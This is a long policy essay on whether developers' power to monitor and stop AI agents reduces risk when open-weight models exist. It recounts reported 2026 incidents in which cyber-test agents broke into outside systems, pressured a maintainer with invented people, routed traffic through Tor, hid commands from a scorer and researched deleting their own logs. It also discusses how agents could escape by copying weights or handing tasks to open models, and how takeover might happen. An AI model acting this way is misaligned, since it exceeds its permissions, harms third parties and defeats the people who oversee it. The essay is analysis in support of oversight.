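OpenAI's use of its power to stop the agents is less reassuring. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had obtained administrator access to an internal software store the day before. On 4 July they overloaded the store, and the next day responders found the break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

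OpenAI cut its agents off six days before they broke into Hugging Face, then let them start again. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

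The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. One of them solved its test problem at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began. Five and a half hours might be a respectable response time against a human intruder, but in the attack on Hugging Face the agents had gone from running code in one place to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

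Stopping the agents didn't remove what they had left behind. Some agents active on 19 July came from a different internal model and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the software store. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 repositories that served as message boards. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked down the weights. It then found one more version still running, with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. Even a lab with full control of its models may not know everywhere they are running.

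Tracing also took days. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its own responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The kind of identifier that Hadfield and colleagues propose would probably not have helped. The agents used leaked credentials that belonged to real users, so a login check would have pointed to the wrong people.

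### Breaches that only the logs revealed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 old test runs, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, identified the three incidents on 24 July, and notified the victims on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

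Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models got online without breaking out. They responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself, but a tether is supposed to work even when the model doesn't stop.

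In the remaining incident, intermediaries did more than the developer to stop the model. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. To register, it needed an email account, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number and all of them failed, but it then found one free email provider that didn't require a number. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. PyPI didn't need to know that an AI model was behind the account to remove the package. Anthropic could have ended the run at any moment, but it didn't know there was a reason to.

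The Medicare case took even longer to reach the people it affected. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI model was working on a research question about medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament:

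| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |

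OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, so the 54 days it took are perhaps understandable, but the further 29 days it took to report the breach are harder to excuse. Its email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

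OpenAI's first account was also wrong or incomplete. In the email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both accounts, the model did not reach individual patients' records. The same review found activity on the websites of three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies, most of it less serious.

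Anthropic and OpenAI found these breaches because they had kept records of what their models did. At least three of the organisations involved, Services Australia and the two that Anthropic reached, had noticed nothing. If the same agents had been running on a private server, only their owner would have had the records, and the owner would have had no particular reason to search them. A tether can therefore be useful months after it is too late to stop the agent, if the developer searches its logs and tells the victims what it finds.

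### The fastest response

AISI's case shows what a tether can do when someone is watching the agents. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

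In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who saw through this and refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The restrictions didn't stop the agent, but they led it to behave in a way that a security team would recognise. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert.

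The alert at OpenAI on 27 June was similar, a general security warning that staff quickly traced to a cyber test. OpenAI's staff let the run continue, while AISI's staff ended theirs. AISI had the advantage of deciding a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when it was much harder to regard odd traffic from a cyber test as harmless.

AISI still took up to three days to notice. Its monitoring was set up to detect data leaving its systems in unusual ways, not to follow the test as it ran. AISI says live monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing monitoring of this kind.

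### Power to stop and ability to notice

In each of these incidents, an accountable organisation had the power to stop the agent. None used it in time to prevent the first unauthorised act, and in the Anthropic and Medicare cases nobody used it at all while the agent was at work. A tether lets an organisation stop an agent, but someone still has to notice the misbehaviour and judge it serious enough to justify interrupting a test.

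How long an agent can do damage depends on how long people take to notice it, decide what to do and act. Faster shutdown switches shorten only the last step. If OpenAI had been able to shut down every model within five minutes, it would have lost fewer secrets on 19 July, but the Medicare breach would have gone the same way. Continuous monitoring of internal tests, with someone on duty authorised to end them, would have helped more than faster switches in all four cases.

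OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both claims are plausible, but neither company has shown that they hold for agents this persistent. If they are true, ordinary customers' agents were watched more closely than the labs' own experimental models, which had fewer safeguards and, at OpenAI, were designed to be unusually persistent. A tethering rule that covered only agents on public sale would not have applied to any of these incidents.

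Labs may also get worse at noticing misbehaviour. METR found that the agents did extensive research on how to alter or delete the records of their own runs. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent successfully disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the problem, and not to avoid being shut down. But the same trick would work against a reviewer searching old transcripts for break-ins, and both labs used such searches to find the breaches that their victims had missed.

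### Handing the task to an open model

Open weights weaken this reply because an agent that can't take its own weights with it may be able to use another model instead. Suppose an agent from a closed lab has reached the internet and controls a machine with a good graphics card. It could download an open-weight model, install an ordinary agent program, and pass on its goal and notes. The new agent would keep running after the lab ended the original run. Investigators might still trace it to the lab through the lab's logs, so it wouldn't be untethered in Cowen and Pearson's sense, but the lab couldn't shut it down.

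Agents already hand work to one another. On the message board at OpenAI, a successor took over much of the organising from the agent that founded it, and agents routinely shared tools and stolen credentials. At AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In both cases the recipients were agents in the same organisation's tests, and that organisation could shut them down too. Passing the work to a downloaded model would be a fairly small further step.

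A successor built on an open-weight model would be less capable than the closed-model agent that built it. When the agents were inside Hugging Face, the best open-weight model they could have downloaded was probably GLM-5.2, because Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights of Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so a successor built on it would probably have got stuck early in an attack as complicated as the one on Hugging Face.

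Limited hardware makes the loss larger, because an agent that controls a single graphics card can only run a much smaller model. It could get round this by using stolen credentials to call a large open model hosted by a company, and the agents in July did collect dozens of access keys for third-party services. But the host can close the account, so the agent is tethered again, though to a company that doesn't know it is serving a misbehaving agent. An agent with a stolen key might as well call a closed model from a different lab, which would be stronger. Open weights therefore give the agent a new option only when it runs them on hardware where no company can cut off its access.

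This protection weakens with time for any given task. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they should match the closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. The date may be later, because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. An agent could then give an open model a job like the July attack without losing much ability, although Hugging Face should be harder to break into by then. A lab's newest agents would still lose several months of ability if they handed over tasks that only they can do.

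Whether an agent would want to hand over its task depends on its goals. An agent that only wants to finish a job has little reason to care which model finishes it, and the agents of 2026 seem to have been like this. An agent with long-term aims of its own would have to rely on a weaker model that might not share them. So handing over makes more sense for an overzealous agent than for a scheming one, the kind people worry about most.

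### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who steals a closed model gets it at full strength, without the capability lag of open-weight models and without the developer's filters, account checks or logs. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone else gets them too, and the model then differs from an open-weight model only in its licence. The thief could be an outsider, an employee or the agent itself.

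A closed model's size offers some protection against agents copying it out. If its files were as large as Kimi K3's 1,561 GB, the transfer would take three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about 35 hours at a tenth of that speed. One private file that the OpenAI agents took from a Hugging Face user's account was 731 MB, roughly 2,100 times smaller. A transfer as large as a whole model should be easy to notice, and unusual outgoing data exposed the agents at AISI.

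However, on 19 July OpenAI took more than three and a half hours after the first alert to stop any runs, so a theft that began at the alert could have finished before anyone intervened if the connection was fast enough. There is no sign that the agents could reach the weights or tried to. Anthropic takes the obvious precaution of running its cyber tests on infrastructure that has no access to its sensitive internal systems. OpenAI has since moved the versions of the model responsible into restricted storage.

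The thief then has to run the model. To run one the size of K3, an escaped agent would have to rent processors from a company that can shut it down, or hijack them without the owner noticing. A government or a large criminal group would find this much easier. The spread of open-weight models probably helps such a thief a little, because free programs like vLLM, which run very large open models efficiently, could presumably be adapted to a stolen one.

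In AISI's tests, models have become increasingly able to complete simplified versions of the steps an agent would need to copy itself to new machines, but AISI cautions that this doesn't mean they could do so under real conditions. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in the 2026 incidents, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. AISI adds that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Both findings are mildly reassuring about what these agents were inclined to do, but they are weak evidence of what a more determined agent could do.

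### Why the known incidents involve closed models

A defender of open weights can point out that the worst incidents so far all came from closed models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other people's systems, while Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself. It seems odd to worry about untethered agents if the tethered ones are causing the trouble.

Part of the explanation is that closed models are several months ahead of open ones, so they become capable of serious break-ins first. The testers had also removed the models' safeguards and set them very hard problems, some of which were impossible by mistake. Open models will reach the same level of ability, and anyone can remove their safeguards, so these conditions aren't unique to closed models.

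The record is also skewed by who keeps logs. The public knows about the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three only because a lab searched its files and reported what it found. A similar break-in by a self-hosted agent might never become public, or the victim might blame an ordinary hacker. Nobody knows how often open-weight agents misbehave, but even if they did so just as often as closed models, closed models would dominate the list of known incidents.

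The operators in these four cases were two leading AI companies and a government safety institute. All were easy to find and none were trying to evade a rule, yet their agents were still dangerous. This weakens the objection to tethering, which assumes that people with dangerous agents will run downloaded models on hardware nobody checks. Requirements to monitor internal tests and tell victims promptly would have applied to all three operators, and the availability of free models would not have exempted them.

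That advantage disappears if the next such agent runs on an open model. *The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter article written shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, says that ten days passed before Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, but that there was at least an identifiable company to hold liable. The article predicts a similar case within months in which the agent runs on an anonymously hosted Chinese open-weight model. A victim who can't find the operator might demand compensation from the model's developer, and that pressure could make companies less willing to publish their strongest models.

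## Whether tethering only the most capable systems lowers total risk

Suppose tethers work well on closed labs' agents but not at all on any others. The total risk of catastrophe might then fall a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much of it comes from each group and whether the groups affect each other.

### An illustrative model

Let p be the chance that agents within reach of a tether cause a catastrophe over some period, and let q be the chance that all the other agents cause one. Nobody has measured either number, so the values below are only illustrations. If the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is (1 − p)(1 − q), and the total risk is

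1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

If tethering cuts p by some amount, the total risk falls by that amount times (1 − q), because preventing a catastrophe at a closed lab does no good if untethered agents would have caused one anyway. The table shows the effect if tethering halves p from 10 to 5 per cent.

| q | Total risk when p is 10% | Total risk when p is 5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |
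| 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 0.5 points |

When q is 50 per cent, the policy lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is less than a twentieth of that risk. This is still a one in forty chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would justify a lot of administrative work.

In this model, tethering is pointless only if q is close to 100 per cent, p was negligible to begin with, or tethers hardly reduce p. If q were that high, it would also be pointless for OpenAI to align its models or lock up their weights, which is a far stronger claim than "anyone can download a model". The break-ins of 2026 make it hard to believe that p is negligible, although none came near a catastrophe. They also suggest that a tether may reduce p very little if nobody monitors the agent.

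A badly designed rule could raise q. If tethering cuts p from 10 to 5 per cent, a rise in q from 5 to 10 per cent would cancel the benefit, but so would a rise from 50 to only 52.6 per cent. So the more dangerous untethered agents already are, the smaller the increase in q needed to cancel the benefit of tethering.

The risk also depends on how many powerful untethered systems there are. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the worry that, unless somebody prevents it, more and more AI systems will be able to improve themselves, even if people learn how to align them. If each such system had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 per cent with ten systems and 63 per cent with a hundred.

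This discounting doesn't apply to harms that add up, such as fraud. If tethered agents steal a billion dollars a year and untethered agents steal another billion, halving the thefts by tethered agents saves half a billion dollars, however much the untethered agents steal.

### If alignment is hard for everyone

The two risks are probably not independent. If it turns out to be very hard to make AI systems do what their developers intend, it will be hard for Moonshot as well as for OpenAI.

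Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, nobody's agents are dangerous. If it is hard, p is 20 per cent and q is 100 per cent. On average, p is still 10 per cent and q is still 50 per cent. But the total risk is now 50 per cent whether or not tethers halve p, because the closed labs' agents are dangerous only if other people's agents are certain to cause a catastrophe.

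The argument that tethering is pointless is stronger here than in the simple model, because it requires q to be extreme only if alignment is hard, rather than on average. If q were 60 per cent in that case, halving p would still lower the total from 34 to 32 per cent.

The connection can also favour tethering, if strong tethered systems protect people from the others. It helps to know first how the danger is likely to be divided between p and q.

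### Why the danger may sit at the top

Some abilities are useless below a certain threshold. An agent that can carry out only nine of the ten steps of a takeover will fail to take over. Kimi K3 was a small example of this in the browser tests, where it scored a little under half as well as the best closed models but never ran a program of its choice on the target. If catastrophe depends on an ability like that, nearly all the risk comes from closed labs for some months, until open models cross the same threshold and the risk appears in q as well.

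Nobody knows how high the threshold for a takeover is. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a misaligned system that expected its developer to delete it might act before it was sure of winning, since a slim chance of success would be better than none. The paper draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all. That would lower the threshold, so open models would reach it sooner. But the pressure to act early should be greatest on models inside labs. A published model would have less reason to hurry, because nobody can delete every copy of it.

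Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. The same should be true of a criminal group or an escaped agent, and downloading a model's weights doesn't provide the chips. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* makes a similar point about commercial use, that open-weight models aren't free because the cost of running one grows with use.

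OpenAI's test in July involved about 1,200 agents. The deployment guidance for Kimi K2.6 describes a small set-up with eight mid-range graphics cards that handled 48 requests at once. Serving 1,200 agents at once would take 25 of these machines, or 200 cards, though fewer would probably do in practice because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. A rich criminal could buy 200 cards, but a hobbyist couldn't, and neither could match a lab that decided to run a million agents.

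Some researchers conclude that computing power will remain the main limit on weaker actors even after the weights are public. If a few responsible companies hold most of the chips and control what runs on them, untethered agents can do only a limited number of bad things. They also can't do much AI research, which makes it harder for them to improve quickly. The limit should help most against attacks that depend on scale, such as breaking into thousands of companies in the same week.

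A hostile system could steal the computing power and money it needs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes one that spreads to every server it can break into and hires people with money from hacked accounts. Spreading is harder for a large model, because hijacked office computers can't run it and the owners of data-centre processors may notice.

Agents inside a lab may also have access to the research that produced them. Scott Alexander writes in an Astral Codex Ten footnote that in 2016 he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open about its work. At the time, he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a frontier lab. Progress turned out to require enormous computing power as well, and people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it.

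Fine-tuning can improve an open-weight model, but a hobbyist can't train the next Kimi K3. An agent working at a lab might have access to the unpublished methods, the training code and the chips. If it were misaligned, it could try to tamper with its own successor, which an agent on a home computer couldn't do.

### Weaker models that never refuse

These reasons all concern loss of control, where the danger comes from what the system can do and tends to do. When a person with bad intentions uses the system, how readily it helps matters as much as how capable it is.

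The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

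He is surely right about misuse, although the contrast is less sharp than the test suggests, because people can often get around closed models' refusals. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed lab can patch its model once it learns of a jailbreak, which nobody can do for the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

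Limited computing power also does little to prevent some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon and help with laboratory problems needs a long conversation, not a thousand agents. Ten million tokens of output would cost $150 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3. Tethering the strongest systems does almost nothing to stop this attacker if a weaker model can provide enough help. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and some skill, and these are probably much better places to intervene.

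The LessWrong essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which one ending has the labs slow down and avoid disaster. The essay accepts that a slowdown could reduce the risk of losing control of systems inside the labs. But it argues that the scenario leaves out the open models of 2025 to 2027, and so doesn't explain how the world gets through those years without engineered viruses or drone assassinations. Some catastrophes require less capability than a takeover does, and they may happen while attention is on the labs.

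In the model, p falls while q keeps rising, which is a serious objection to relying on a slowdown alone. It is a weaker objection to tethering, because a lab can monitor its agents, and stop them when they misbehave, without giving up much of its lead.

### Strong systems as defenders

The calculation so far assumes that tethering affects only p. If tethered systems are also good at protecting people from untethered ones, tethering can lower q too, and this may reduce total risk more than the drop in p does. Suppose q is 50 per cent and tethering halves p from 10 to 5 per cent. This alone lowers the total from 55 to 52.5 per cent. If the tethered systems also lower q to 45 per cent, the total falls to 47.75 per cent, and defence accounts for nearly two thirds of the reduction. Defence matters most when q is high, which is also when the objection to tethering seems most convincing.

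AI control is a field that looks for ways to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their developers. Some people in the field think the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, align or control their systems, even while others run misaligned systems without any safeguards. The controlled systems can defend against attacks, compete with the uncontrolled ones for resources, and speed up research, including safety research.

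Alexander similarly expects that if closed models are aligned, the balance between attack and defence will favour people even after open models match today's closed ones, because defenders will have stronger models by then.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) provides part of the theory behind this. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Suppose people with aligned AI hold 99 per cent of the world's chips, money and other resources, and an unaligned AI holds 1 per cent. The people could divide their share into 99 equal parts and copy the AI's strategy with each, which should give them about 99 per cent of the influence. They could probably do better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

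In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes about what they want. An AI that respects its user's wishes will respect the mistaken ones too, while an unaligned competitor takes advantage of them. Some strategies may also be too complex for people to understand and therefore to copy. Christiano himself worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

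The assumption is also about gaining influence, not about surviving. If the holder of the 1 per cent releases a pathogen, whoever holds the other 99 per cent gains nothing by doing the same. Whether strong systems can lower q therefore depends on how easy an attack is to stop, which varies a lot between kinds of attack.

### Where attack is easier than defence

An attacker usually needs only one of the many weak points a defender has to protect, so defenders add layers. If an attack has to get past three independent layers and each stops 80 per cent of attacks, fewer than one attack in a hundred gets through. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the Swiss cheese model, because each slice has holes but a stack may have none that go all the way through.

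The layers help only in the domains they cover. If an attacker can win outright with a pathogen, excellent protection against hacking makes no difference. The analysis's "single domain theorem" states that the whole defence fails if an attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. The analysis rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present, though it describes its ratings as speculative.

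The theorem is true almost by definition, so its relevance depends on whether such a domain exists. Software doesn't seem to be one, because people can patch it. Biology might be, because better AI can speed up vaccine design but can't do much to speed up making and delivering a billion doses.

Defenders also have to obey the law. The same analysis goes through the forms a defensive AI could take:

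- A private security company can protect its clients' own servers but has few legal options beyond them.
- The police can act only once somebody has broken a law, and only on their own territory.
- An army or a secret service can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.
- An AI that advises a head of government can do whatever the constitution allows.

A hostile system can ignore all of these limits, but defenders may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, and they don't need to hide. The analysis doesn't show which advantage is larger.

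Tethering makes the legal handicap worse, since a tethered defender has an owner who is accountable for anything it does. Suppose an agent on a rented server abroad is attacking a hospital. An untethered defender could break into the server and switch it off. A tethered one would have to phone the hosting company, because the defender's owner would be liable if it did anything else. This is slower, although most people would want the defender to be restricted in this way.

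The analysis also gives reasons to doubt that aligned systems will simply outcompete the others. They could take so much of the paid work that a rogue system would struggle to earn money, but this competition wouldn't keep it from stealing, and a takeover may not require much money.

Steve Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that powerful, well-intentioned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning systems with roughly the full range of human abilities) would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack the resources.

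Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society probably won't solve this. The remaining options he sees are extreme. They include preventing anybody from building an AGI, by force if necessary, and relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept correction from people. The second option is the opposite of tethering. A tether gives people grounds to trust a strong defender, but if attack is easy enough, a defender that has to wait for permission may lose.

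Alexander, Byrnes and AI control researchers may disagree less than they seem to. Alexander is discussing systems that are only months ahead of their rivals, in a world where people have noticed the danger. Byrnes is worried about attackers so capable that one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. The optimists have the better case on hacking by current models, but not on engineered pathogens.

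### Defenders who need an open model

Some people who run open-weight models on their own machines are defenders, and closed models have sometimes refused to help them. So q should not include every untethered model.

The best-known case is Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models through commercial services. Their requests contained large numbers of real attack commands and malicious programs, and the providers' filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and used it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. This took hours instead of the usual days.

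Some accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits the detection to a separate monitoring system, which uses a language model that the company doesn't name. The company used GLM-5.2 afterwards, for the analysis. It was a good choice, since CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, a month before the attack.

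Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. But Hugging Face said in its statement that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

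Sacks also publicised a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that the claim came from a single developer and isn't a benchmark result. SaferAI's unfinished test of Opus 4.7 is better evidence that the problem extends beyond Hugging Face.

The attackers in this case were running closed models without safeguards, while the victim was offered only the safeguarded versions. A tether could have narrowed that gap. If an AI company knows that a customer is Hugging Face's security team, it can relax the filters, as Anthropic already does for security professionals who pass a check. But approval may come too late for a victim who applies only after the attack has begun. Hugging Face also had another reason to keep the work in-house, because the logs referred to live credentials that it didn't want to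 share.

One case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers. According to The Next Web, Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He has a point about hospitals. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had the hardware and staff to set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency. Hardly any hospital could have done the same.

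The Hugging Face case favours tethering the strongest systems over restricting everybody, because a rule that applied only to the newest closed models would have left the company free to do what it did.

### Power in the hands of the owners

A tether protects people from an agent that disobeys its owner, but not from an owner who gives a terrible order, and it may make such an owner more dangerous by making the agent more reliable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that some people might want their own AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would run the world better. An aligned system would then try to take over on its owner's behalf.

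The model can include this as a further independent risk, r, that the owners of the strongest systems use them to seize power. Total risk becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r). If tethering cuts p from 10 to 5 per cent but raises r from zero to 5.3 per cent, total risk stays about the same, whatever q is. Nobody knows whether a tethering rule would raise r by that much, but a rule that left three companies in charge of every strong agent could conceivably do so.

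Hendrycks and colleagues describe the worst outcome as a "strategic monopoly", in which one state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) controls its rivals completely. At home, AI surveillance might keep a totalitarian government in power for good. Alexander worries about something milder and perhaps more likely. Owning open weights makes a person independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks this could decide whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". SiliconANGLE quotes Sacks as calling the leading closed labs a duopoly, by revenue, that wants the government to get rid of its open-source competition.

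Much of this is an objection to banning open weights rather than to tethering, since a rule that makes OpenAI monitor its own agents doesn't stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. But the objection does apply to the argument that tethered systems can defend everybody else. Christiano's 99 coalitions win because they start with 99 per cent of the resources, and computing power limits weaker actors only while stronger ones hold most of the chips. A larger advantage would help the tethered systems protect everybody else, but it would also leave everybody else less able to resist if the systems' owners turned against them.

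Many independent owners would be safer than one, provided they could cooperate against an attack. It would also help if outsiders could see what the owners' agents were doing. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a small group working in secret would most likely end up with superhuman systems that it wrongly believed to be aligned. The group might keep its own government in the dark, or persuade the president that secrecy was essential, so that he would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The systems would still be formally tethered, but only the group could cut them off, and it would see no reason to.

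## Writing a tethering rule that does not drive users to open models

If a badly written tethering rule makes closed models irritating enough, some customers will download an open model or rent one from a host abroad. The closed-model company will then no longer be able to monitor their agents or cut them off. This could leave people less safe than they were before the rule, even if the tethers work well on everyone who stays.

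### Gomes on displacement

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects that if governments severely restrict access to models and offer no alternative, people will turn to informal channels, poorer countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western rules. His argument concerns limits on open-weight models, so it applies to tethers on closed models only by analogy.

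Gomes's evidence is also indirect. He notes that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled NVIDIA processors. That shows what buyers will do when they can't get a product legally, but they can still get a tethered model legally. He also cites the two million public models on Hugging Face and the free programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that run compressed models on home computers. Both grew without a tethering rule pushing people towards them.

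The closest evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. So people do get round rules they find inconvenient. But public AI tools are usually company-hosted chatbots, so most of these employees had probably swapped their employer's oversight for another firm's. Gomes cites no evidence that compares behaviour before and after a rule was introduced.

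He usefully distinguishes restriction alone from restriction with an approved alternative, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access. He expects the alternative to keep more people inside the system, though not those determined to evade it.

### What has moved users so far

The best data on switching between models come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. Switching is much easier there than for a company that has built its software around one supplier, so OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most.

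Price alone seems to have a weak effect on which models people use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. It compared different models rather than tracking customers through a price change. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a mid-2025 study in which closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well.

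A year later the picture had changed. The table gives Taboga's estimates of weekly traffic, in trillions of tokens.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell sharply in six months while their traffic nearly tripled. Most of the drop must therefore come from new work that went to other models, though some customers did leave. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, with no tethering rule involved.

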